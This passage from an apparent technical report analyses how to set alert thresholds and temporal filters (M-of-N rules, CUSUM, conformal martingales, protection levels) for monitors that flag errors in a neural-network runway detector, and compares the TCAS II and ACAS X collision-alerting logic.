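If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. About 999 in 1,000 alerts just above that threshold are false, but they are still worthwhile under the rule.

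In an invented month of flying, the monitor gives p = 50% at 10 moments and p = 0.2% at 1,000 others. The first group contains 5 errors and the second 2. A false alert carries a penalty of 1 and a miss a penalty of 1,000. Alerting only on the first group produces 5 false alerts and 2 misses, for a total penalty of 2,005. Alerting on both groups produces 1,003 false alerts and no misses, for a total penalty of 1,003. Under the rule, alerting on both groups is therefore better, although only 7 of the 1,010 alerts are true.

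That result assumes that the crew responds to every alert. With 1,010 alerts, the crew would have to respond to at least 86% of them to do better than with the 10, and the experiments on unreliable alarms give little reason to expect this when only 0.7% of the alerts are true. Each false alert also does more harm than the one before, but the formula treats the harm as fixed. The rule is much better suited to software that discards bad frames, because false alerts don't make software less likely to respond to later ones.

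The rule also needs probabilities that are well calibrated near zero. If the true chance of an error is eight times the stated one, the nominal threshold of 0.1% is really 0.8%, and the monitor gives no alert for errors that warrant one under the rule.

### Fixing the false-alert rate

A designer who can't quantify the harm of a miss can instead set a permitted alert rate, then choose the threshold that catches the most errors within it. Suppose the limit is one false alert per 1,000 approaches. If each approach has 900 frames, the frames are independent, and a single rejected frame triggers the alert, the monitor can reject about one correct frame in 900,000. The monitor on internal values that Dario and colleagues tested rejects 8.3% of correct frames, about 75,000 times that limit. Successive frames are strongly correlated, so the true limit is looser.

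The designer then has to accept the resulting hit rate. The table shows how much a strict limit on alerts lowers it, assuming the scores of correct and wrong frames follow normal distributions of equal width. The separation d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

| Separation (d′) | Wrong frames caught at 8.3% false alarms | Wrong frames caught at 1.1 false alarms per million |
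|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 23% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 61% |

The monitor on internal values caught 20% of wrong frames, which corresponds to a separation of about 0.5, so under this budget it would catch almost none. However, an error that lasts many frames gives a monitor more than one chance to catch it.

The false-alert budget can depend on what other navigation equipment the crew has. An FAA study of satellite-guided approaches gives limits for satellite receivers that provide lateral guidance only. A receiver may give a false alert with a probability of up to 0.002 in any hour if it supplements other navigation equipment, but only 0.00001 if it is the primary means of navigation. The stricter limit makes sense because a crew that loses its primary source has more to replace. The example budget for the runway detector works out to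 one false alert per 25 hours of monitoring, or 0.04 per hour, which is 20 times the limit for supplementary equipment.

### How much testing a budget takes

If a monitor gives a false alert on 1 approach in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n approaches is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. A test of 3,000 approaches without a false alert therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most the permitted 1 in 1,000. This is an example of the rule of three, by which the 95% upper limit on an event's rate is about 3/n after n trials without the event.

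At 90 seconds each, 3,000 approaches make 75 hours of video. Developers can run the test on recordings, because they can tell whether an alert was false without a crew's response, but they can't reuse the recordings they chose the threshold with. A single false alert during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 approaches. A monitor that only just meets the permitted false-alert rate has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-approach test, and one with a tenth of that rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

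The result applies only to conditions like those in the recordings. It also contains no information about the hit rate, which developers have to measure on approaches where the detector fails.

### Several monitors under one budget

The budget limits what reaches the crew, so if any of several monitors can trigger the alert, they have to share the budget. The combined false-alarm rate is never more than the sum of the separate rates, however much the monitors overlap. Three monitors with equal shares of the example budget would each get about 0.37 false alarms per million frames. In the test by Dario and colleagues, the separate rates added up to 47% of correct frames, but the combined rate was 39% because some frames failed more than one check.

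Dividing the permitted false alerts equally among the monitors is rarely the best choice. A designer can shift some of them to whichever monitor catches more additional errors per additional false alert, until this ratio is the same for all monitors.

False alerts can account for only part of the permitted risk of losing guidance, because other failures also contribute to it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) permits a probability of 8 in a million per 15 seconds, from all causes. The FAA study allocates half of that to false alerts from the receiver's own monitoring. A runway system would likewise have to reserve part of its allowance for camera or computer failures.

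### Scoring an alert by what happens after it

Hit rates and false-alarm rates count an alert as correct whenever the detector was wrong, even if the alert came too late or the crew would have managed without it. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, judges alerts by their consequences. His method uses probabilistic models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the human response to estimate how often alerts are unnecessary and how often collisions still happen. A designer can then choose a threshold from the system operating characteristic, a curve that shows the trade-off between unnecessary alerts and collisions.

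To apply this to the runway detector, a designer would simulate the rest of each approach twice, once with an alert and once without. The alert is unnecessary if the approach ends safely without it, and successful if the approach ends safely with it. The table gives invented results for a detector that has drawn its box around a taxiway instead of the runway.

| Distance at the alert | Time left | Safe without the alert | Safe with the alert |
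|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 60 s | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 nautical mile | 30 s | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 nautical miles | 6 s | 60% | 75% |

All three alerts are hits in an ordinary count, but when judged by outcome, the earliest is almost always unnecessary and the latest fails a quarter of the time.

A designer can't get these figures just by watching a system in service. Winder and Kuchar (2000) explain in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* that an alert changes what happens next, so nobody sees what would have happened without it. They add that an unnecessary alert can itself cause an accident. For example, a crew that breaks off a good approach because of a false alert may climb into other traffic.

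One report compares three alerting rules for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. The Precision Runway Monitor alerts a controller when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths. A NASA system, Airborne Information for Lateral Spacing, alerts pilots when it predicts a near collision unless someone acts. A system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulates the escape manoeuvre, a climbing turn, and issues an alert when the probability of a collision during that manoeuvre reaches 0.001.

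An out-of-distribution flag works like the forbidden strip, since it signals a departure from normal without predicting harm. A probability of error is closer to NASA's prediction. None of the monitors that Dario and colleagues tested works like the MIT rule. Applied to the runway detector, that rule would delay an alert until the crew was about to lose its last safe way out. This would avoid many unnecessary alerts, but it requires a model of what the crew can still do.

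The MIT threshold and the cost-based threshold are both 0.001, but the MIT threshold limits the risk that remains after the alert. In *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, Carpenter and Kuchar chose it to match the estimated safety of the Precision Runway Monitor, which is one accident per 1,000 blunders that trigger alerts.

The method's weak point is its assumption about how people respond. The MIT system assumes that the pilot performs the escape manoeuvre perfectly, but Pritchett and Hansman's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (1997) reports that pilots delay their response or don't follow the commands exactly. The experiments on operators provide no response data for modelling alerts about a neural network's uncertainty. Later work by Winder and Kuchar, *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov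 Decision Processes*, also accounts for future chances to alert.

### Protection level and alert limit

Satellite navigation bases its alerts on the protection level, a bound on the position error. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes this bound as holding with a specified probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. The system computes the protection level continuously and compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that the operation can tolerate. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable and the crew has to use another source.

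The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the start of an unsafe error and the alarm reaching the user. Satellite augmentation systems broadcast corrections and error bounds. For these systems, *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* (Renazé, Bourga and colleagues) measures the delay from when the error exceeds the protection level.

The FAA study uses these values for approaches with vertical guidance down to 200 feet above the ground:

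| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Time to alert | 6 s |
| Probability of an error beyond the protection level for longer than the time to alert | 1 in 10 million per approach |
| Probability of a false alert | 4 in a million per 15 s |

Trials showed that smaller errors also matter, because a vertical error above 15 metres can greatly increase the crew's workload. The study therefore also requires the monitor to have at least a 50% chance of detecting a fault that causes an error this large.

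An alert-rate budget limits false alerts but not misses, whereas these satellite navigation requirements limit both. If the measurements are too poor to meet both limits, the protection level grows and the system becomes unavailable more often. Most of the resulting notices would count as false if the monitor were judged by the model's output, because the position error is usually much smaller than the protection level. In satellite navigation, they count as lost availability instead, but a crew that loses guidance in mid-approach may see little difference.

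The requirement allows about one false alert per 42,000 approaches of 90 seconds each. Demonstrating this by counting would take 125,000 approaches without a false alert, and demonstrating the limit on misleading errors would take 30 million without a misleading error. Nobody can observe that many approaches before certification, so satellite navigation relies on a statistical model of the errors, supported by long records of how often satellites fail.

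The study also assumes that each 15-second interval is a single chance of a false alert, so it allows each sample the same 4 in a million as the whole interval. If the 150 frames in an interval were independent, each could have only a 150th of that.

### Checking runway corners like satellite signals

The landing network that Valentin and colleagues built applies part of this approach to a camera. They adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a satellite receiver uses surplus signals to check the signals against one another. Their software fits the aircraft's position and attitude to the four predicted runway corners and measures how far each of the eight image coordinates lies from where the fit puts it. It divides each mismatch rᵢ by the predicted spread σᵢ and adds up the squares:

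s = Σᵢ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

If the errors are normally distributed and the spreads are correct, s follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each coordinate left over after the fit. The probability that a good frame exceeds a threshold t is then e^(−t/2). A false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of 9.2, and a rate of 1.1 in a million gives 27.4.

The researchers trained the network on 10,093 images from LARD, the dataset that Dario and colleagues also used, and validated it on 1,261 others. The version they used for the check placed the corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels. On the validation images, s closely followed the theoretical distribution. They then imitated a failure they had seen, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They kept the network's predictions and moved the reference points on the runway by that distance.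 The resulting values of s were clearly separate from the normal ones.

This is stronger evidence than the results for the three simple monitors, but it concerns a single large fault, and the paper gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, even zero false alarms in 1,261 images would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 400. A threshold for a rate of 1 in a million depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the study has no data. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* gives some support for using a normal distribution, because that distribution fitted runway corners much better than human joints, but this evidence is also mainly about ordinary errors.

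The researchers say the check gets weaker as the corners' errors become more correlated, and can't detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated. Satellite receivers have the same limitation. In the FAA study's example, wrong data about the Earth's orientation would make the signals from all the satellites consistent with the same wrong position.

Implementers should follow the paper's text rather than its printed algorithm. The algorithm's last step is wrong because it rejects a frame when the probability density of s is high, which is typical of good frames.

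### When the spreads are wrong

The predicted spreads were slightly too narrow, and the researchers suggest widening them by about 20% for safety-critical use. This correction has a large effect on a strict budget. If the true spread is k times the predicted one, s grows by a factor of k², and a planned false-alarm rate f becomes f^(1/k²). The table applies this to the example budget, assuming independent frames.

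| True spread ÷ predicted spread | Good frames rejected, per million | Approaches with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 73 | 1 in 16 |
| 1.5 | 2,300 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 32,000 | practically all |

A change in conditions, such as haze, has the same effect if it makes the errors larger and the network doesn't widen its spreads to match. A threshold that keeps to the permitted alert rate in clear weather could then give a false alert on most hazy approaches.

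Predicted spreads that are too wide make false alerts rare but also make faults harder to detect. At the example budget, a fault has to produce a mismatch of about 5.2 predicted standard deviations to have roughly an even chance of detection. If the predicted spreads are 25% too wide, the mismatch has to reach about 6.5 true standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues recommend erring towards wide spreads because this keeps the check more sensitive, but their formula implies that it makes the check less sensitive. A better reason to err towards wide spreads is that they also widen the stated bound on the position error.

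An airline that expected one false alert in 1,000 approaches but got one in 16 would almost certainly notice within 50 approaches. A fall in the hit rate could go unnoticed for years, because the only sign would be the absence of alerts.

### Protection levels for a camera

The 2025 landing paper could reject a frame but gave no protection level for the frames it accepted. Bruvik and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, supply one. For each direction, such as height, it has two parts:

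protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The first part covers an undetected fault, where λ is the mismatch size at which the check's probability of a miss equals the permitted maximum, and g is the position error per unit of mismatch for the worst possible fault. The second part covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position estimate and k depends on the permitted risk.

The researchers set the check's threshold from a false-alarm budget of 1 in 100,000. They also allow a 1 in 100,000 risk that the error exceeds the protection level, split equally between noise and faults. They assume that each corner is badly wrong in 1 image in 10,000, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. The check can miss about 1.2% of these faults and stay within their share of the risk, 5 in a million. With these inputs, k is about 4.6 and λ is about 7.

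In one simulation, the runway is 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, and the errors in the image have a standard deviation of one pixel. From 2 kilometres away, the protection level along the approach path exceeds 700 metres, and the sideways and vertical levels are tens of metres. If another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude, the levels fall to less than 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. At 1 kilometre, increasing the number of reference points from 4 to 30 cuts the level along the path from over 400 metres to under 26.

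The vertical protection level of 6 metres is well within the 35-metre alert limit for satellite approaches, but the permitted risk in the simulation is 100 times higher than for those approaches. The protection level is also proportional to the pixel noise, so if the estimated spread of that noise is 20% too narrow, the protection level is 20% too small.

The assumed fault rate is the least certain input. Satellite operators have historical records of faults, but Bruvik and colleagues say nothing comparable exists for neural networks. With four corners and unknown attitude, the method can cover a fault in only one corner at a time. Under the assumed rate, two corners fail together in about 6 images in 100 million, which is negligible. If each corner failed in slightly more than 1 image in 1,000, double faults alone would use up the whole permitted risk, and the system could not provide any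 protection level.

That calculation also assumes that the corners fail independently. A network that misidentifies the far end of the runway misplaces both far corners at once, as in the 184-metre failure. The check caught that fault, but with only four corners, the protection level offers no guarantee against similar ones.

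## Filtering flags over time: persistence and hysteresis

The example budget of one false alert per 1,000 approaches was hard to meet partly because a single rejected frame was enough to alert the crew. An alerting system can instead wait until the flags persist. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes the same problem with security cameras, where a fire detector reacts to clouds and steam. Alarms from single frames would make even an accurate detector unusable, so the system raises an alarm only after a detection lasts several consecutive frames.

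### Rules for starting and ending an alert

An M-of-N rule starts an alert when at least M of the last N frames are flagged. The example filter uses 8 of 10. A rule that requires consecutive flags is the special case where M equals N, and a single unflagged frame restarts its count.

A moving average uses the monitor's score instead of a yes-or-no flag. In one common form, the average A at frame t is:

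Aₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Aₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the newest score and λ is its weight. With λ = 0.2, if the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average passes 0.8 at the eighth frame. The average depends on the size of each score, so one very large score can start an alert by itself.

Hysteresis uses a higher threshold to start an alert than to end it. For example, an alert might start at 8 flags in 10 frames and end only when the count falls to 3. With a single threshold of 8, a count that moved between 7 and 8 could switch the alert on and off several times a second. Alarm software from the European Southern Observatory accepts separate "on" and "off" temperatures for an overheating detector. NASA's reference software for detect-and-avoid alerts also has optional hysteresis. Its documentation warns that clearing the software's cache erases the hysteresis information. The host program can trigger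 this by requesting results before it has supplied all the data for a time step.

A minimum display time keeps an alert visible for, say, five seconds so the crew can read it. The detector may recover during that time, leaving the message out of date. Neither hysteresis nor a minimum display time prevents the first false alert, and both make it last longer.

### An 8-of-10 filter on the runway detector

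The figures here are arithmetic, based on the rates that Dario and colleagues measured on separate images. If a monitor flags each frame independently with probability p, the chance of at least 8 flags in a window of 10 frames is:

P = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The monitor on internal values flags 8.3% of correct frames, so about 8 windows in 100 million would trigger a false alert. The 900 frames of an approach contain 891 overlapping windows, so at most about 1 approach in 13,000 would produce a false alert, which is well within the budget.

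However, the monitor flags only 20% of wrong frames, so about 1 window in 14,000 would trigger an alert during a real error. Even if the detector were wrong for the full 90 seconds, the crew would get an alert on at most 6% of such approaches. The filter works only with a monitor that flags most frames during a failure:

| Frames flagged during a failure | Windows that trigger the alert |
|---|---|
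| 20% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |

Loosening the rule to 4 of 10 would raise the alert rate to 12% of windows with an error, but it would also trigger alerts in about 0.7% of windows without one. That is far too many when an approach contains 891 windows.

These results assume that frames are independent. If one patch of haze instead affected every frame of an approach alike, the monitor would flag either all of them or none. About 1 approach in 12 would then give a false alert, over 1,000 times as many as with independent frames. If the monitor also flagged either all or none of the frames during a real failure, it would catch one in five lasting failures.

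A flag on a single frame multiplies the odds of an error by 2.4. An alert from the filter would multiply them by about 850 if the frames were independent, but still only by 2.4 if they were identical, because ten copies of a frame contain no more information than one. The multiplier for a real approach is somewhere between these two figures, and a developer has to estimate it from recorded approaches.

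The runway-corner check by Valentin and colleagues treats each image separately. With a single-frame alert, the example budget required a threshold of 27.4 on their mismatch score. If frames were independent, an 8-of-10 filter would let the check reject about 11.5% of good frames within the same budget, so the threshold could fall to 4.3. The check would then detect much smaller faults, if they lasted. But the same network locates the same corners in every frame, so its errors probably recur, and lowering the threshold this far could cause the check to greatly exceed the budget.

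### When successive frames share their errors

The effect of shared errors is easiest to calculate for an average. If each frame's score has noise with variance σ², and any two frames have a correlation of ρ, the average of N frames has variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

Averaging 10 independent frames cuts the standard deviation to 32% of its single-frame value. If the frames have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 74%, and averaging more frames can't bring it below 71%.

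Weather can also raise the false-flag rate for a whole approach. Dario and colleagues added synthetic fog to their images at three increasing strengths, and the image monitor rejected 41%, 79% and 94% of the frames that the detector got right. Even if the frames were otherwise independent, the 8-of-10 filter would trigger on 1.5%, 66% and 98% of windows containing only correct frames. Because an approach contains many windows, most approaches in even the lightest fog would produce a false alert.

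*Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a drone tracker that locks onto a person only after three consecutive consistent detections and approval by a second check on how the person moves. It still made 24 false locks in two minutes of footage chosen to test for them, mostly in a video of dense vegetation. The paper describes the sample as thin and the rate as dependent on the environment. A plant that resembles a person in one frame will probably do so in the next two, so requiring three frames adds little protection against this error.

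A model trained on sequences can detect more complex patterns than a count can, but so far the gain is small. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for objects that a car's laser-based detector misses. The monitor summarises the detector's internal values in each frame and passes up to eight successive summaries to a small network. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a missed object scores higher than one without. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

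With the best set of internal values, using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a threshold that caught 95% of frames with a missed object, the share of good frames flagged fell from 82% to 76%. In a separate comparison using more of the detector's layers, most of the AUROC gain came from the second frame:

| Frames used | Time covered | AUROC | Good frames flagged when catching 95% of failures |
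|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single moment | 0.679 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.694 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.692 | 83% |
| 8 | 3.5 s | 0.697 | 77% |

Yatbaz and colleagues also tested the detector's highest confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance, probably because frames with missed objects contain more objects and so tend to have a higher top score. Filtering can reduce noise but can't make a misleading signal useful, and averaging this score over four frames lowered the AUROC to 0.423.

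### Delay and brief failures

A failure may begin up to a tenth of a second before the first flagged frame, so the filter delays the alert by up to 0.8 seconds, or about 50 metres of flight. The delay is longer if the monitor fails to flag some of the wrong frames. A 0.8-second delay is short compared with the 6 seconds allowed for satellite-guided approaches, but at 0.08 nautical miles from the runway it takes a third of the remaining time.

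The filter also suppresses alerts for real failures that are too short. If the detector draws its box around a taxiway for half a second and then recovers, even a perfect monitor raises at most five flags, too few for an alert. This is reasonable for the crew, who could do little about a fault that has already ended, but the navigation software would receive five wrong positions while the aircraft flew 31 metres. The software should therefore discard each flagged frame immediately, and the filter should control only the crew's alert.

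Brief failures that keep returning are more dangerous. If the detector is repeatedly wrong for seven frames and then right for three, no window contains eight wrong frames. A perfect monitor would flag 630 of the 900 frames without triggering an alert. A second rule over a longer period, such as 100 flags in 300 frames, would catch this pattern.

A 2008 accident shows how the timing of errors can let them through a filter in ordinary avionics. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), covers Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. At 37,000 feet, one of the aircraft's three air data units began to send intermittent false values, including spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers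 were injured.

The computers compared the three units' values and, when they found a large deviation, held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. According to FlightGlobal, the algorithm could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because it accepted as valid a spike that came just after the hold expired. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators as saying that this was the only known case of this failure in over 28 million flight hours.

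Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. The new software checks each angle-of-attack signal for inconsistency or oscillation and, if it finds a problem, ignores that air data unit for the rest of the flight. This is an extreme form of hysteresis, since the unit stays excluded even if its signal looks normal again. It suits an aircraft with two other units, but under the same rule a crew with only one runway detector would lose it for the rest of the approach after a single false rejection.

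### Cumulative tests

An M-of-N rule forgets everything older than its window. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running total of the evidence. Each frame adds:

xₜ = ln [P(result if the detector is wrong) / P(result if the detector is right)]

For the monitor on internal values, a flagged frame adds ln(0.198 / 0.083), or 0.87, to the total, and an unflagged frame adds ln(0.802 / 0.917), or −0.13. The detector is judged wrong when the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α) and right when it falls to ln(β / (1 − α)), where α is the permitted chance of a false alert and β is the permitted chance of a miss. With α = 2% and β = 10%, these boundaries are 3.81 and −2.28.

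If frames were independent, this test would take about 5 seconds on average to reach a decision during a real error. This is much better than the 8-of-10 filter, which would almost never detect an error with this monitor. But the 2% false-alert probability applies to each test. While the detector is working correctly, a test lasts about 4 seconds on average, so about 21 tests fit in one approach, and roughly a third of approaches would produce a false alert.

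The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, suits continuous monitoring better. It never lets the total fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't delay the response to a new failure:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with an alert when Sₜ > h

The trace below uses the same boundary of 3.81 for both tests.

| Frame | Flag | Wald's running total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | none | −1.30 | 0 |
| 11 | yes | −0.43 | 0.87 |
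| 12 | yes | 0.44 | 1.74 |
| 13 | no | 0.31 | 1.61 |
| 14 | yes | 1.18 | 2.48 |
| 15 | yes | 2.05 | 3.35 |
| 16 | yes | 2.92 | 4.22, alert |
| 17 | yes | 3.79 | |
| 18 | yes | 4.66, alert | |

The 8-of-10 filter would still have only 7 flags at frame 18 and would need one more.

For independent frames, the average number of frames between false CUSUM alerts is at least eʰ, where h is the alert boundary. The example budget of one false alert per 900,000 frames requires a boundary of about 13.7. During a real error, the total rises by an average of only 0.065 per frame, so it takes about 21 seconds to reach that boundary, and the aircraft flies 1.3 kilometres in that time. CUSUM can eventually produce an alert from this weak monitor, but far too late for a 6-second limit. If the monitor flagged 80% of wrong frames, the delay would be about 1 second.

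These calculations fail if the software counts the same evidence repeatedly. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, describe a drone system that adds up evidence about events on the ground until the total reaches 3.81 or −2.28, boundaries that correspond to error rates of 2% and 10%. On one flight, its image-and-text model ran 12 times, but the software added the latest answer to the total 1,443 times, about 120 times per answer. Venkat and Anjali therefore don't present 2% and 10% as the system's actual error rates. They also note that halving the detector's frame rate would roughly double the time to an alert based on the same answer. A runway monitor would have a similar problem if it counted the same patch of haze ten times a second.

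### Martingale monitors

Wald's test and this form of CUSUM require the flag rate during failures, which is hard to measure for failures nobody has seen. A conformal martingale requires only scores from normal operation. For each frame, the monitor computes a p-value, which is the share of calibration examples with scores at least as unusual. It then multiplies a running value M, which starts at 1, by:

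ε × p^(ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 1% multiplies M by 5, one of 25% leaves it unchanged, and one of 50% multiplies it by 0.71. Five frames in a row with p-values of 1% raise M from 1 to 3,125. If the p-values are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses α = 0.001, which gives a threshold of 1,000. If the monitor reset M to 1 before each approach, this threshold would meet the example budget however many frames the approach contained.

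Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested an early monitor of this kind on a simulated car with automatic braking. They trained the distance-measuring network in light rain, then let the rain increase beyond the training range in 92 of 200 runs. In one of these, the network's error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The monitors detected all 92 shifts and, depending on their settings, gave 0 to 2 false alarms in the other 108 runs. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to about 1 second.

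The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the monitor can meet a strict false-alarm budget. Even with zero false alarms in 108 runs, we could only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 36. The researchers also searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently using the same runs. In all 105 runs of a second experiment, the monitor detected painted lines meant to mislead a self-driving car, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the alarm correctly reported unfamiliar input, but there was no crash to prevent.

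Cai and Koutsoukos warn that M would keep rising even on familiar images, because successive camera images are not independent. One version of their monitor therefore multiplies only the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. This limits the growth, but the guarantee for the whole run no longer applies. The other version generates several reconstructions of each frame and computes a p-value for each, but these p-values all come from the same view of the road.

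A calculation in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows how badly dependence can break such a guarantee. In one example, each p-value in the top quarter of the range multiplies the evidence by more than 1.25, so 31 in a row would take it past 1,000. Such a run would be extremely unlikely by chance if the frames were independent, but it would have a 1 in 4 chance if one patch of haze gave all 31 frames the same p-value.

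*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) handles dependence differently, testing each observation against what a model predicts from the preceding ones. It doesn't assume that the observations could have come in any order. A runway monitor could similarly predict the next box from the last one and the aircraft's motion, and count only unexpected differences as evidence. The monitor would need a reliable motion model, and it could miss a box that stayed on the same taxiway throughout, because that box might move exactly as predicted.

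The permitted false alarms can also be distributed unevenly over time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which monitors learned functions meant to show that a system stays safe, limits the chance of a false alarm by step t of an episode with K steps to:

α × a^(−(K − t))

With a = 1, the limit is α throughout. With a = 1.01 and 900 frames, only about 1% of the permitted risk is available in the first half of the approach. This suppresses early false alarms but also makes early detection harder, and an alert helps a crew most while there is still time to act. Values of a below 1 raise the limit above α.

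*WATCH* (2025) instead adapts its martingale to mild changes in the data and raises alarms only for extreme or harmful ones. This could keep changes in light from triggering alerts, but an adaptive monitor may also learn to treat a fault as normal. Venkat and Anjali observed this in a simpler system that learned which places were usually occupied. They parked a pickup truck as a test event, but it stayed in view for the whole flight, so the system learned to treat a vehicle there as normal and never reported it.

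## ACAS X: collision alerts optimised against nuisance rates

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, takes into account whether an alert could safely come a few seconds later. Persistence filters and cumulative tests don't; they measure how strong the evidence for a fault has become. The developers of ACAS X gave a computer a probabilistic model of encounters between aircraft, set a penalty for each alert and each collision, and had the computer work out when to alert. ACAS X issues hazard alerts about traffic, but the same method could in principle time function alerts about a neural network.

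### The fixed rules of TCAS II

ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large transport aircraft must carry worldwide. TCAS II issues traffic advisories, which point out nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. A resolution advisory is an urgent instruction, even though "advisory" is also the name of the lowest level of crew alert.

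*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules TCAS uses. The software divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to get the time until the two would meet if that speed stayed constant. For two aircraft 6.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, this time is 26 seconds. A similar division gives the time until they reach the same altitude. If the aircraft could come too close in both range and altitude within a threshold time, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. The thresholds depend on altitude. The software then selects a direction and, according to an expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the least disruptive vertical rate that meets its separation criteria.

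These rules often trigger alerts in ordinary traffic. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts recorded around busy US airports occurred during normal operations. About half came from aircraft passing 500 feet above or below each other under visual separation. TCAS always alerts when two level aircraft approach head-on, 500 feet apart vertically, even though nothing is wrong.

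Engineers can't easily change TCAS to remove such alerts. Its last revision, version 7.1, took nearly six years despite making only a few changes. Kochenderfer and colleagues say nobody remembers the justification for some of the rules, and the Flight Safety Foundation's expert says only a small group of people really understand the code.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X replaces the rules with a Markov decision process. This is a model of repeated decisions in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action taken and chance. It has four parts:

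- The state describes the encounter, for example by the relative altitude, both vertical rates, the time until the aircraft pass each other and any advisory already in force.
- The actions are the possible advisories, plus silence.
- The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, allowing for uncertainty in the aircraft's motion and the pilot's response.
- The costs apply to near mid-air collisions and to starting, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

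A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether a near collision has happened. If J₀(s) is the cost of ending in state s, the lowest expected cost with k steps left is:

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

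Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. During development, a computer solves this equation for one step before closest approach, then for two steps, and so on. It stores the expected cost of each action in a lookup table, which the aircraft carries. The table grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. With 20 values for each variable, four variables give 160,000 states and five give 3.2 million.

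In flight, the sensors don't reveal the exact state, so the tracking software supplies a set of possible states, each weighted by how likely it is. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) explains that the system combines these weights with the costs in the table to select a single action, and repeats this every second. The example table below uses invented costs.

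| Possible vertical separation | Weight | Cost of silence | Cost of a climb advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 feet | 0.7 | 5 | 25 |
| 300 feet | 0.2 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 feet | 0.1 | 400 | 45 |
| Weighted average | | 51.5 | 28 |

The most likely separation is 600 feet, where silence is the better choice. A system that used only this estimate would stay silent, and the TCAS trackers supply only a single estimate. ACAS X would issue the advisory because there is a 10% chance that the aircraft are almost level. If better measurements later put nearly all the probability on 600 feet, silence would become the better choice.

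The pilot receives only an instruction such as "climb" and never sees the weights. The sensor uncertainty affects which instruction ACAS X gives and when, but ACAS X does not issue a separate alert about the uncertainty.

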